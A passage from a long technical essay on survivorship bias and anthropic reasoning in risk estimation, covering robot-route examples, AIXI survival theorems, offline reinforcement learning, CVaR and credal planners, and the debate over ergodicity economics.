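Toby Crisford had reached the same conclusion two years earlier, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, by replacing extinction with something harmless. On Crisford's imaginary planet, each catastrophe has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, find fewer catastrophes in their history than the true rate would produce. It would be a mistake for them to correct their estimate, even though the argument for a correction seems to apply to them too, because once they have counted the catastrophes, the colour of the sky adds nothing to what they know about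 the rate. If extinction does warrant a correction, it must be because nobody can observe their own extinction.

Crisford uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that this difference is irrelevant. A player chooses at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is not evidence, the player still has no idea which gun they chose and should be willing to swap guns for a trivial reward before a second round.

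A player who swaps guns has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, because one of the two shots always comes from the dangerous gun. A player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance. Someone betting on which player survives would favour the one who keeps the gun.

In a comment on the essay, Jonas Moss objected that Crisford had used a likelihood that is not available to survivors. An analyst with what Moss calls a bird's-eye view sees every world, whether or not it survives, and should use the joint probability of k events and survival. Survivors have a worm's-eye view and see only worlds that survived, so they should use the probability of k events given survival. In the table above, the bird's-eye likelihood favours p = 1/11 by 72 to 1, and the worm's-eye likelihood favours p = 1/2 by about 4 to 1.

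Moss illustrated this with someone who draws worlds at random until one has a blue sky, then shows you only that world. You should condition on the blue sky in that case, and Moss saw no relevant difference between that case and existing only in worlds that survive. But drawing worlds this way selects a sample as David did. It is certain to end with a survivor, whereas nobody replaces a lone robot that has been unlucky.

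Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe a procedure without this guarantee. A program simulates a universe in which beings may or may not arise. If any do, the program picks one at random and returns its details. Otherwise, it reports that there were none. Because the program might have found nobody, finding a being is evidence about the simulated universe. This seems closer to the case of a single robot, which might not have survived.

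The roulette example later led Moss to reconsider. It seemed incoherent to Moss to condition on survival when estimating the risk but not when deciding whether to take it again. Moss now thought the example favoured the bird's-eye view or "something else entirely", but was still uncomfortable with pretending that anyone could have observed their own non-existence.

Moss's original comment now begins with a note that Moss no longer endorses "the arguments of this post", meaning the comment, not Crisford's essay, which has its own label of "extremely uncertain". Moss's formula for the conditional likelihood is still correct for samples that contain only survivors by design.

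Philosophers still disagree about whether observers should treat their own existence as evidence or take it for granted from the start. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that nobody should expect to observe a lifeless world, but argues that this does not explain why there is a life-bearing world to observe.

The robot's case is simpler than humanity's because the robot existed before its record began. It could have written down a prior before its first trip and then treated each safe return as new evidence. The formula from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gives the same answer, because τ is zero for an agent that can make estimates from the start, and the correction disappears.

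### Self-sampling and self-indication

Humanity could not write down a prior before its history began, so its case raises a further question about how many people exist. Thomas introduces this question with an example in which Jacob tosses a coin to estimate its chance of heads. Each time the coin lands heads, Jacob's dog barks with probability 1 − q. The dog never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence is no further evidence about the coin, just as survival is no further evidence about p once Jack has counted the eruptions. But a fatal eruption, unlike a bark, prevents later generations from existing.

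Two principles describe how someone should reason when hypotheses predict different numbers of observers. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence supports hypotheses that make it more likely, which tends to favour those with more observers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers, called the reference class. Brewer and colleagues note that SSA does not specify which observers belong to this class.

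In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter called trammell worked out a small example. A planet has one observer per year and lasts at most two years. The risk of extinction at the end of the first year is either 50% or 10%, and the two are equally likely in advance. An observer in the second year knows that the planet survived. Ordinary updating gives a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, that the risk was 50%. SSA and SIA also give 36%. If survival were not evidence, the probability that the risk was 50% would stay at one half.

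The two principles differ if the planet could last for a third year, with the same risk at the end of the second. For an observer in the second year, SIA still gives 36%, but SSA gives 40%. The commenter attributes the gap to the doomsday argument, which holds that finding yourself early in history is evidence that history will be short. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the principles also differ if there is a second planet. With two planets that last at most two years each, SSA gives 38.5%. In both cases the observer should still lower the 50% prior considerably.

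SSA keeps the probability at 50% only if there are many planets and the reference class includes only observers in the second year. Such observers will almost certainly exist somewhere whether the risk is 50% or 10%, so their existence favours neither figure. This resembles the case of the owner who sends 1,000 robots along one route and then looks for a survivor.

Crisford also found that the correction requires both conditions, and considered the second arbitrary. It is unclear, for instance, whether humanity's reference class should contain observers living 4.5 billion years after their planet formed or 100,000 years after they developed language. Crisford adds that Bostrom, who co-wrote the anthropic shadow paper, has argued elsewhere that anthropic conclusions are scientifically respectable only if they do not depend much on the reference class. Finnveden briefly searched the shadow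 paper and found no mention of reference classes.

Jessica Taylor's essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) discusses the claim that surviving the Cold War is not evidence of anything, because people would find themselves in a surviving world even if nuclear war had destroyed 99% of possible worlds. As the title indicates, Taylor argues that the self-sampling assumption (SSA) does not support this claim either.

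Thomas does not rely on either principle. He thinks people should match their degrees of belief to known chances in normal situations, without first settling how a coin toss might affect the number of people who ever live. He expects this to be controversial. But rejecting his principle is not enough to defend the correction, since ordinary versions of SSA and SIA also treat survival as evidence of lower risk.

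### Correct on average and wrong on every risky route

Survivors can be right on average even if everyone on a dangerous route underestimates the danger. Suppose 2,000 robots each travel a different route. Half the routes are harmless and half carry a 1% risk of destruction per trip. The robots know these proportions but not which kind of route they are on.

After 300 trips, all 1,000 robots on harmless routes and about 49 of those on risky routes have survived (0.99^300 is 4.9%). By Bayes's rule, each survivor estimates a probability of 0.049/(1 + 0.049), or 4.7%, that its own route is risky.

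| | Harmless routes | Risky routes |
|---|---|---|
| Robots launched | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Survivors after 300 trips | 1,000 | 49 |
| Each survivor's probability that its route is risky | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Each survivor's estimate of its risk per trip | 0.047% | 0.047% |
| True risk per trip | 0% | 1% |

The survivors' probabilities are well calibrated, since 49 of the 1,049 survivors, or 4.7%, are on risky routes. Their average estimate of the risk per trip also equals their average true risk. Yet the 49 on risky routes each estimate their risk at less than a twentieth of its true value.

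The 49 robots cannot fix this by reasoning differently, because their records are identical to those of the 1,000 robots on harmless routes. If the 49 raise their estimates because they survived, the 1,000 must do the same. With the conditional likelihood, a clean record is equally likely on both kinds of route, so all 1,049 survivors would keep their estimates at 50%. That estimate would be closer to the truth for the 49 but much too high for the survivors as a group.

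The rule of three also fails for these survivors. After 300 safe trips, its exact version gives a 95% upper bound of 0.994% per trip, just below the true 1% on the risky routes. Only about 4.9% of the robots launched on those routes complete 300 trips and get this wrong bound, but that includes every survivor.

The averages matter if the robots have to act on their estimates. Suppose each survivor can make another trip on its current route or switch to a slower one known to be harmless. As before, a completed trip scores 90 points, destruction scores −10,000 and the slower route scores 80. If the robots estimate a 4.7% chance of being on a risky route, they stay on their current route, and the 1,049 survivors earn an average of about 85 points each. If they keep their estimate at 50%, they expect only about 40 points from that route, so they switch and earn 80.

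If the penalty for destruction is 100,000 points instead, staying earns about 43 points on average, and even the robots at 4.7% should switch. An owner who wants more caution can justify it by the size of the penalty, without changing the probability.

Will Howard initially thought that decisions might still require a correction. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, he proposed a game in which a player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and puts it back. A red ball means death. After an unknown number of draws, the player must choose between drawing once more and accepting a fixed 10% chance of death. Everyone who reaches this choice has seen no red balls, so after many draws they will estimate a low risk and draw again, even if 20% of the balls are red. Howard argued that the player might do better to stick with the prior, whereas someone who had watched harmless practice draws could rely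 on the observed frequency.

Finnveden asked how the two players could rationally choose differently if they had the same beliefs and preferences. After thinking more and simulating the game, Howard withdrew the objection. Players with dangerous jars do choose wrongly if they reach the choice, but few reach it. Most players who do have jars with few red balls, and Bayes's rule accounts for this. Howard found no exceptions when varying the game's settings, but had not proved that there were none.

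All these results require a sound prior. If 99% of the routes had been risky, about 83% of the survivors would be on risky routes after 300 trips. A surviving robot that wrongly assumed that 50% were risky would still estimate a 4.7% chance that its own route was risky. Its clean record would be the same in either case, so it would have to learn the true mix of routes from another source.

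## What learning agents conclude from having survived

An agent that updates correctly on its own survival will judge its surroundings safer the longer it lasts. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a version of this for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs, and updates the weights by Bayes's rule. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but any error it makes about its own risk can't be due to sloppy inference or a narrow choice of hypotheses.

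AIXI takes an action, receives a percept (an observation and a reward), and then takes the next action. Some of the programs it considers eventually stop producing output, and no general method can identify them in advance. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at that step, because AIXI cannot act again without a percept. If the probabilities add up to 0.99, the estimated chance of death is 1%.

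Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance as it is to treat it as a chance of death, since a hypothesis that runs out of predictions need not imply that the agent dies. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. The theorems about survival avoid part of this problem because they assume a true environment that ends the agent's run with some probability.

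### Survived risks

Any risky environment has a safe twin, constructed by scaling up the probabilities of the percepts until they add up to 1. The twin produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds of the true, risky environment against its safe twin never rise, and fall every time the agent survives a step that could have killed it.

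With a constant 1% risk per step, each step the agent survives multiplies the odds that the environment is risky by 0.99. An agent that starts at even odds will be at about 0.37 to 1 after 100 steps and 1 to 23,000 after 1,000. The odds fall faster when the risk is higher. At 50% per step, ten steps bring them down to 1 to 1,024. Only the agent's death could be evidence that the environment is risky, and the agent cannot learn from that. The surviving robots in the previous section made the same update, which left them right on average but wrong on every risky route.

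A second theorem is weaker than it appears because it concerns only runs that never end. In those runs, as the number of steps grows without limit, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death goes to zero with probability 1, even in a risky environment. But under a constant 1% risk, the probability of such a run is zero. The proof adds up the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe twin, weighting each step by the chance that the agent is still alive. At a constant 1% risk, those weights add up to only 100, so the total would be finite whatever AIXI believed.

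An agent can have a positive chance of surviving forever only if the risk per step falls toward zero. If the risk at step t is 1/(t + 1)², for example, half of all agents survive forever, and a risk estimate that goes to zero is correct for them.

For agents that will eventually die, the result about odds is more informative because it holds at every step. With a 1% risk of death per step, about 1 agent in 23,000 survives 1,000 steps. A survivor that considered only the true environment and its safe twin, and began with even odds between them, would now estimate its risk at about 0.00004% per step.

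### Dangers the agent never tests

The odds change only when the agent takes a risk. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff, where one action is always safe and the other, jumping off, is certain death. AIXI never jumps, and it would survive its safe steps whether or not jumping were fatal, so surviving them gives it no reason to stop believing in the danger. It becomes sure it will survive on its present course, but it can still believe it would die if it acted differently.

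Wyeth and Hutter give an example of how an agent can lose such a belief. One action gives a reward of 1 per step. Another gives 2, but each use has a 50% chance of ending the run before the reward arrives. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Always taking the first action is then worth 1. Always taking the second is worth 2/3, but would be worth 2 if the action were harmless.

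Now suppose the agent is unsure whether the second action is dangerous. It should avoid that action as long as it puts the probability of danger above 75%. An agent that starts at 90% will never try the action, so its estimate will stay at 90%. But if someone makes it take the action twice and it survives both times, its estimate falls to 69%, and from then on it will choose the action itself.

An agent that estimates its risk correctly may still not be cautious. AIXI counts death as zero reward. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, but seeks death if they are all negative, because zero is then the best outcome available. As with the delivery robot, the designer has to decide how bad destruction is.

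### What a learner's memory contains

Most reinforcement learning systems estimate the value of actions from stored experience, without keeping a list of possible worlds. Many store past transitions in a replay buffer and sample from it repeatedly during training. Each transition consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

In a simulation, a crash is one more transition, and often a very informative one. If the learner is destroyed, its last transition either never reaches the replay buffer or is lost with it. The buffer of any robot still training therefore contains only trips it survived. Some systems also use the buffer to fit a model that predicts what will happen next. If the model reproduces the frequencies in the buffer, none of the trips the robot simulates with it will end in the robot's destruction.

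Learners can also forget failures they did record. As a policy improves, unsafe events become rarer and make up less of the training data. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), the part of the system that predicts danger can then forget earlier kinds of failure. The paper's system keeps unsafe transitions in a second buffer and draws a fixed share of each training batch from it. For the delivery robot, this buffer would be empty unless someone had restarted the robot after a failure with its record intact.

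*Position* (2025) argues that further fine-tuning on known data does not help agents that treat rare catastrophic states as impossible. As long as they do so, a gap remains between the value they expect and the value they will get.

### Why aversion to risk is not enough

Two methods that a designer might use to make a learner more cautious cannot account for outcomes to which the learner assigns zero probability. One is to minimise CVaR, the average loss over the worst share of outcomes. The other is distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean.

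*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent definition of CVaR that makes the reason clear. CVaR at the 5% level is the worst average that reweighting the outcomes can produce if no outcome's weight may exceed 20 times its probability. With complete data on the direct route, the weight on destruction rises from 1% to 20%, which gives the −1,928 points calculated earlier. In a survivor's record, destruction has a probability of zero, so its weight stays at zero. A distributional learner can therefore have a bad tail only if its data contain bad outcomes or it assumes a distribution shape that includes them.

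Löhr and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that plans a route from a fixed set of data. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so the car crashes on about 27% of drives along it. The detour takes 26 steps and is always safe. The short route has the higher expected reward, 20.4 against 14. The data contain 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell but only 1 to 50 of each hazard cell.

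The paper compared three planners. One maximised expected reward using the observed crash frequencies, and it usually drove through the hazard. A second used the same frequencies but minimised the average loss over the worst 10% of outcomes (the CVaR). It also drove into the hazard whenever the data contained no crash there.

The third planner also minimised CVaR, but over a credal set, a range of crash probabilities that remain plausible given the data. For a cell with n observations and no crashes, the range runs from zero to 1 − 0.15^(1/n), which is the exact version of the rule of three with 0.15 in place of 0.05. The upper limit is 85% after one observation, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. This planner never crashed, however few observations it had.

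On a larger map, a belt of 329 hazard cells lay across the short route, each with a 1.2% chance of a crash. The CVaR planner without the credal set took the short route with 67 observations of each hazard cell. With 90 observations it crossed the belt in 73% of runs, and it was safe only from 167 observations onwards. The credal planner took the detour from the first observation.

The slow improvement is probably related to how planners use records with no crashes. With 67 observations, about 45% of hazard cells would show no crash by luck, compared with 34% with 90 observations and 13% with 167. A planner looking for a safe path can join these cells into one that looks safe. On the small map, the reward-maximising planner sometimes went around a cell with a recorded crash and so crossed a fourth hazard cell.

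Crashes were missing from these data only because the samples were small. Credal sets protect against that problem, but they can fail if crashed cars leave no record. The hazard cells would then look clean however many cars drove through them. After 1,000 clean observations, the credal planner's upper limit for a hazard cell would be 0.19%, the same as for an ordinary cell, so its estimates would give no reason to take the detour.

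In the same paper's medical example, a simulated hospital must decide whether to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis carries the largest loss. Löhr and colleagues varied how many patients with an unusual form of sepsis appeared in the training data. SQwash, a method that trains on the worst cases in each batch, avoided catastrophic decisions if there were any such patients, but with none it did as badly as ordinary training. The credal method's average loss in the worst 10% of cases hardly changed, at 6.9 with no such patients and 6.4 with 120. However, Löhr and colleagues set its decision threshold using separate validation data in which these patients appeared at their natural frequency, so the method used some evidence of them even when the training data had none.

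Learning can go wrong even when the data include a few catastrophes. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) trained neural networks to hedge a stock option against rare price jumps. The networks minimised CVaR, the average loss, over the worst 0.1% of outcomes, which is only 50 cases in a sample of 50,000. One version calculated CVaR directly from those cases, and the other extrapolated it from a curve fitted to a larger set of high losses.

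The direct and extrapolating versions had the same average error in ordinary tests. In 3,000 test scenarios drawn from the most extreme 0.1% of option payoffs, the average error was 17.49 for the direct version and 10.03 for the extrapolating one. Training on more data, up to 400,000 simulated price paths, did not steadily improve either version. Extrapolation had a fair chance of working here because the simulation recorded every loss, including the largest.

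### Learners that stay close to their data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of past experience and cannot try anything new. Some of these agents behave safely even though their data contain few or no failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central danger as having to estimate the consequences of actions that the data never show. Many offline algorithms deal with this through pessimism, penalising actions that lead outside the data.

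Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimism can keep an agent safe even when its rewards are wrong. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. They replaced the true rewards in the data with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. In one dataset, the robot had lasted an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. After training on that dataset with an algorithm called ATAC, the robot lasted 808 steps with the true rewards and at least 997 with each of the three wrong ones.

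They attribute this to a "survival instinct" that the agent acquires from the penalty for leaving the data. Runs in the hopping data stop when the robot falls, so bad positions soon lead to states with no data. The agent can stay within the data for a whole run only if it keeps hopping. A learner that only copies recorded actions lacks this protection, because an action can be common in the data and still lead outside them a few steps later.

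For the tests with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the data but kept the steps before them. A recorded fall counts as a place where the agent can stay forever, so a pessimistic agent could remain within its data by falling over. Deleting the falls made the learner safer, because the gap after the remaining steps marked where the danger was. If the whole record of each destroyed robot is missing, there may be no such gap, because surviving robots have used the same street many times.

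The effect also depends on the task and the algorithm. In another task, a simulated runner's attempts all lasted 1,000 steps, so staying within the data was little indication of good performance. Agents trained on wrong rewards in that task mostly did no better than the behaviour in the data. IQL and CQL, two popular algorithms with weaker or less explicit pessimism, often failed to keep the hopping robot upright when the rewards were wrong.

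Li and colleagues also proved that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy stays within them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will with high probability visit only safe states. To test this, they removed every transition that carried a safety cost from 16 datasets in a safety benchmark. ATAC then stayed within the benchmark's cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, and a similar algorithm, PSPI, on 6. The best specialised safety algorithm for each task, trained on the full data, stayed within the limit on 7.

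Removing unsafe transitions in this way deliberately creates a record without failures. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) uses a similar filter, but warns that a policy fitted to the filtered data can still give some probability to states outside that data. The filter works only if someone knows which transitions were unsafe. Every trip through the crowd in the delivery robot's record ended well, so an analyst would find nothing to remove.

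Pessimism protects an agent from unfamiliar actions, but not from a hidden risk in familiar ones. In a small grid world with lava, Li and colleagues used a method that penalizes an action in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state. The penalty after 10,000 survived trips is a tenth of the penalty after 100, so each survived trip makes the direct route more attractive, whatever its true risk. If all the recorded trips were on the direct route, the method would discourage the robot from trying the safe one. Löhr and colleagues' credal planner has a similar limitation, since it prefers the detour only if the data include enough observations of the cells along it.

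A test dataset from *RAMAC* (2025) can illustrate the combined effect. About 80% of its 10,000 recorded actions are of a type that pays around 9 points but has a 5% chance of a 40-point penalty. The rest pay around 5 points with no such risk. With complete data, the common type has the higher mean, 7 against 5, but its worst 5% of outcomes average about −31, so a learner that minimises risk has good reason to avoid it. If the penalty destroyed the agent and those 400 or so records were missing, the common type would have both the better mean and the better worst cases. It would also still be more familiar, so a learner that was both risk-averse and pessimistic would choose it.

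## Ruin, and the difference between time averages and averages over many agents

A robot that knew its exact risk of destruction could still choose the direct route if it judged each route by its average trip. This error is separate from survivorship bias and comes from confusing two kinds of average. An ensemble average, which equals the expected value, is the average over many agents or parallel runs at one moment. A time average is the long-run average along one agent's own path.

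Baumann and colleagues call rewards ergodic if the average over infinitely many runs at any time step equals the average over time along any single endless run (apart from exceptions with probability zero). Suppose a coin toss before each trip decides whether a robot earns 80 or 90 points. Both averages are then 85. If a single toss on the first day instead assigns each robot to an 80-point or a 90-point street for life, the average over many robots is still 85, but each robot's own average is either 80 or 90.

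### The coin game

In the standard example, a player tosses a fair coin each round. Heads adds 50% to the player's wealth and tails takes away 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But over many rounds a player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A typical player therefore loses about 5% a round.

After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36 points. They average 110.25, but only one of the four is above 100. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 13,000 points and the median is about half a point. About 14% of players have more than they started with, and about 1% have more than the expected wealth.

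Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular learning algorithm that maximises expected reward, on a version in which the player chooses what share of its wealth to stake. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. The median player finished with 0.00025 points, and the mean was 115. When they ran the same policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000, because the larger sample included a few enormous wins.

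PPO's data was complete, since wealth in this game shrinks but never reaches zero, and losing players therefore keep playing and having their losses recorded. PPO learned a losing policy because it was trained to maximize expected wealth, which is the wrong objective for anyone who cares how a typical player does.

### The two routes over a lifetime

On the direct route, a robot completes 99 trips on average before the one that destroys it (0.99/0.01). At 90 points per trip, its expected lifetime total is 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total after 112 trips and keeps earning points.

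The safe route pulls ahead well before then. Over n trips, the expected total is 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) for the direct route and 80n for the safe route, which puts the safe route ahead from the 23rd trip. Direct trips take half as long, so if both robots work without a break, the safe one needs about 1,900 time steps to catch up.

So maximising expected value is not always a mistake. The robot goes wrong because it scores one trip at a time, and it would choose the safe route if it maximised its expected total over 23 or more trips. In the coin game a longer horizon does not help, because staking everything gives the highest expected wealth however many rounds remain.

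The direct route's average of 89 points per trip is also a sensible guide for an owner who replaces each lost robot, because the fleet then earns that average, less the cost of replacements. For that owner, the direct route is better as long as a new robot costs less than the break-even penalty of 910 points. Without replacements, the average over the original fleet falls below 80 by the 12th trip and eventually approaches zero, and each robot's own time average also approaches zero.

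If every attack is fatal, the chance of ruin within n trips is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of an attack on each trip, p, is 1%, the probability that a robot has been destroyed reaches 99% after 459 trips. Lowering p to 0.01% only delays ruin, and half the robots are destroyed after about 6,900 trips. If a robot survives an attack with probability q, its chance of being destroyed on each trip is p(1 − q) instead of p.

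### Gambler's ruin

Ruin is not certain if an agent can build up a reserve that makes later losses less dangerous. Suppose a gambler wins a point with probability w on each toss, loses a point otherwise, and goes broke at zero. Let r be the chance of ever falling one point below the starting level. The gambler either loses the first toss or wins it and later falls two points, so

r = (1 − w) + w × r².

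The solutions are r = 1 and r = (1 − w)/w. If w is at most ½, r is 1 and ruin is certain for a gambler who never stops. If w is above ½, the gambler's wealth tends to rise and the smaller solution applies. A gambler with x points has to fall one point x times to go broke, so the chance of ruin in this case is ((1 − w)/w)ˣ.

With a 51% chance of winning each toss, a gambler with 10 points has a 67% chance of eventual ruin, while one with 100 points has a 1.8% chance. The average gain per toss is the same for both, so a gambler who looked only at that average would miss most of the difference between their prospects.

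### A wrong estimate and a wrong objective

Survivorship bias makes the robot misestimate p. Even if it knows p, it has the wrong objective if it judges by the average trip. The table shows which route it chooses in each case if it expects to make 1,000 trips.

| | Compares average trips | Compares expected totals over 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that p is 1% | Direct (89 against 80) | Safe (80,000 against 8,910) |
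| Takes p to be zero from its own record | Direct (90 against 80) | Direct (90,000 against 80,000) |

The robot chooses the safe route only if it has both the right estimate and the right objective. If its estimate comes from a survivor's record, looking further ahead increases the direct route's apparent advantage from 10 points to 10,000.

A time average does not remove survivorship bias, because a path that has not yet ended in ruin contains no ruin. Suppose each round of a bet has a 99.9% chance of adding 1% to the player's stake and a 0.1% chance of wiping it out. About 61% of players who stake everything each round will still be playing after 500 rounds. Their records will show steady growth of 1% a round, even though they will eventually lose everything if they keep betting this way.

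A player who knew about the 0.1% chance of a wipe-out and wanted the highest long-run growth would stake about 90% of their wealth each time. Holding back 10% would also improve the player's data, because they could record a wipe-out and keep playing. But a player with only the survivor's record would see no reason to hold anything back.

### Ergodicity economics and its critics

The coin game comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory. The programme mainly criticises expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk. In that theory, a utility function describes how much a person values each level of wealth, and the person chooses the option with the highest expected utility. In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, Peters traces the theory's problem to the idea, from statistical physics, that time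 averages equal expected values. When the two are equal, a model can largely ignore time.

In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) propose instead that people maximise the long-run growth of their wealth. To calculate this growth, Peters and Adamou transform wealth so that its changes become ergodic. Wealth needs no transformation if gains and losses are fixed amounts, but if they are percentages, as in the coin game, the transformation is the logarithm. Heads then adds 0.405 to the logarithm of wealth and tails subtracts 0.511. The average change is −0.053 a round, which corresponds to the typical player's loss of about 5%.

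The logarithm is also a common utility function. In a paper revised in September 2026, Peters and Adamou generalise this match, showing that for a broad class of ways wealth can evolve, maximising expected utility also maximises long-run growth if the utility function equals the transformation. On this view, people's caution depends largely on how their wealth grows and less on their personality. They say this makes the theory testable, because a change in how wealth grows should change people's apparent utility function.

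Many economists think the theory solves a problem they had already solved. Roger Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, gives the standard answer that people care about risk as well as average gains, and that economists represent this with a utility function such as the logarithm. Someone with logarithmic utility would refuse to stake everything in the coin game.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, add that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions and applies even to a choice that one person makes once. Peters and Adamou object that nobody ever experiences an expected utility. Doctor and colleagues reply that nobody needs to, since any decision under uncertainty involves imagining outcomes that will not happen.

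They also give an example in which maximising growth seems absurd. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving a tiny fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000. B has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving the person with $10 million, but A has the higher average growth rate because B's rare loss is so extreme.

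Peters and Adamou's growth criterion concerns the long run. Over 10,000 rounds, B would have a 63% chance of at least one collapse, but the criterion is little help to someone who faces only three rounds. Under the criterion, any chance of losing everything outweighs any possible gain, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Whether a robot should be that cautious depends on how long it will operate and what its owner loses if it is destroyed.

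Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares ergodicity economics with expected utility theory on how to divide savings between stocks and a safe asset. If stocks return 7% a year on average with 25% volatility and the safe asset returns 2%, maximising growth means putting 80% in stocks (0.05/0.25²). Expected utility theory divides this share by the investor's degree of risk aversion, which gives 80% at a risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility) and 40% at a risk aversion of 2.

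Toda mainly objects that ergodicity economics has produced few testable predictions beyond this one. He asks what someone who earns, saves and spends over three periods of life should do under the theory. In their revised paper, Peters and Adamou extend the theory to more kinds of wealth growth, but they frame decisions as choices between ways for wealth to evolve, which leaves out the spending Toda asked about.

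The two sides also disagree about the experimental evidence. Meder and colleagues gave people 312 choices between gambles that added or subtracted money and 312 between gambles that multiplied it. Participants were more cautious with the multiplying gambles, as Peters's theory predicts. But in a comment on a preliminary version, Doctor and colleagues noted that only ten randomly chosen rounds from each series counted towards the final payment, so it was wrong to analyse each choice as if it were the only one. They also thought people might avoid the multiplying gambles because these were harder to assess.

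Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with "a new metaphysical justification" in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. They argue that no general theory of decision making under uncertainty can do without psychology. In a *Reply* published alongside the paper, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) say that Ford and Kay wrongly take the theory to apply only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They add that the theory has made successful predictions that differ from those of expected utility theory. Ford and Kay maintain in their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that their criticism remains unanswered.

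Neither theory would help a robot that has only its own record, because Peters and Adamou compare them by assuming that the decision-maker knows every possible outcome and its probability.

### Learning algorithms that aim for long-run growth

Several learning algorithms use these ideas. In the coin game, Baumann and colleagues replaced PPO's usual reward with the change in the logarithm of wealth. The median player then finished with 5,645 points instead of almost nothing, and the mean was 15,883. Under the Kelly criterion, the best stake for long-run growth is 25% of wealth each round, which gives growth of about 0.6% a round. The median player following this policy would have about 50,000 points after 1,000 rounds, so PPO still fell well short of it.

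The logarithm works here because the rules are known. When the rules are unknown, Baumann and colleagues learn a transformation from data. They record one run, measure how the size of the changes depends on the current total, and rescale the total so that changes are about equally large at every level. With a transformation learned from a run in which the agent staked everything, PPO reached a median of 17,517 points. Results vary between training runs, so this result does not show that the learned transformation is better than the logarithm.

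They also tried the method on two simulated control tasks. In one, the algorithm had to balance a pole on a cart, and the pole was twice as long in testing as in training. The transformation helped slightly. In the other, a robot arm had to reach a target, and one of its segments was 50% longer in testing. The ordinary algorithm did about as badly as possible, while the version with the transformation still succeeded.

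The algorithm in Sheng and Baumann's *Beyond expected value* (2025) doesn't need to learn a transformation first. It maximises a weighted mix of expected reward and an estimate of long-run growth based on the geometric mean, the average suited to quantities that multiply. It did better than a standard algorithm at landing a simulated spacecraft with every weight they tried for the growth estimate, and at balancing a pole with most weights.

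It is unclear how much these gains have to do with avoiding catastrophe. For the landing task, the growth estimate adds the rewards from two steps, takes the square root of the total's absolute value, and restores the sign. A loss of 100 points therefore counts as −10, and a gain of 100 as +10. This reduces the weight of large losses, whereas a logarithm makes the loss of nearly everything count for far more. Sheng and Baumann's theory also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes destruction.

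In a third method, described by Baumann and colleagues (2026), the agent faces the same choice repeatedly within each training episode, so that it experiences how gains and losses compound. They note that researchers have so far applied all three methods only to fairly simple tasks. The simulations also recorded every failure, whereas a transformation learned from the trips the delivery robot survived would be based on a steady 90 points per trip.

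### When the agent and its owner bear ruin unequally

Even an agent that knows the odds and plans for its whole future may take risks that its owner would reject. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study this with survival bandits in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. In a survival bandit, the payoffs go into a budget, and the agent has to stop when the budget reaches zero.

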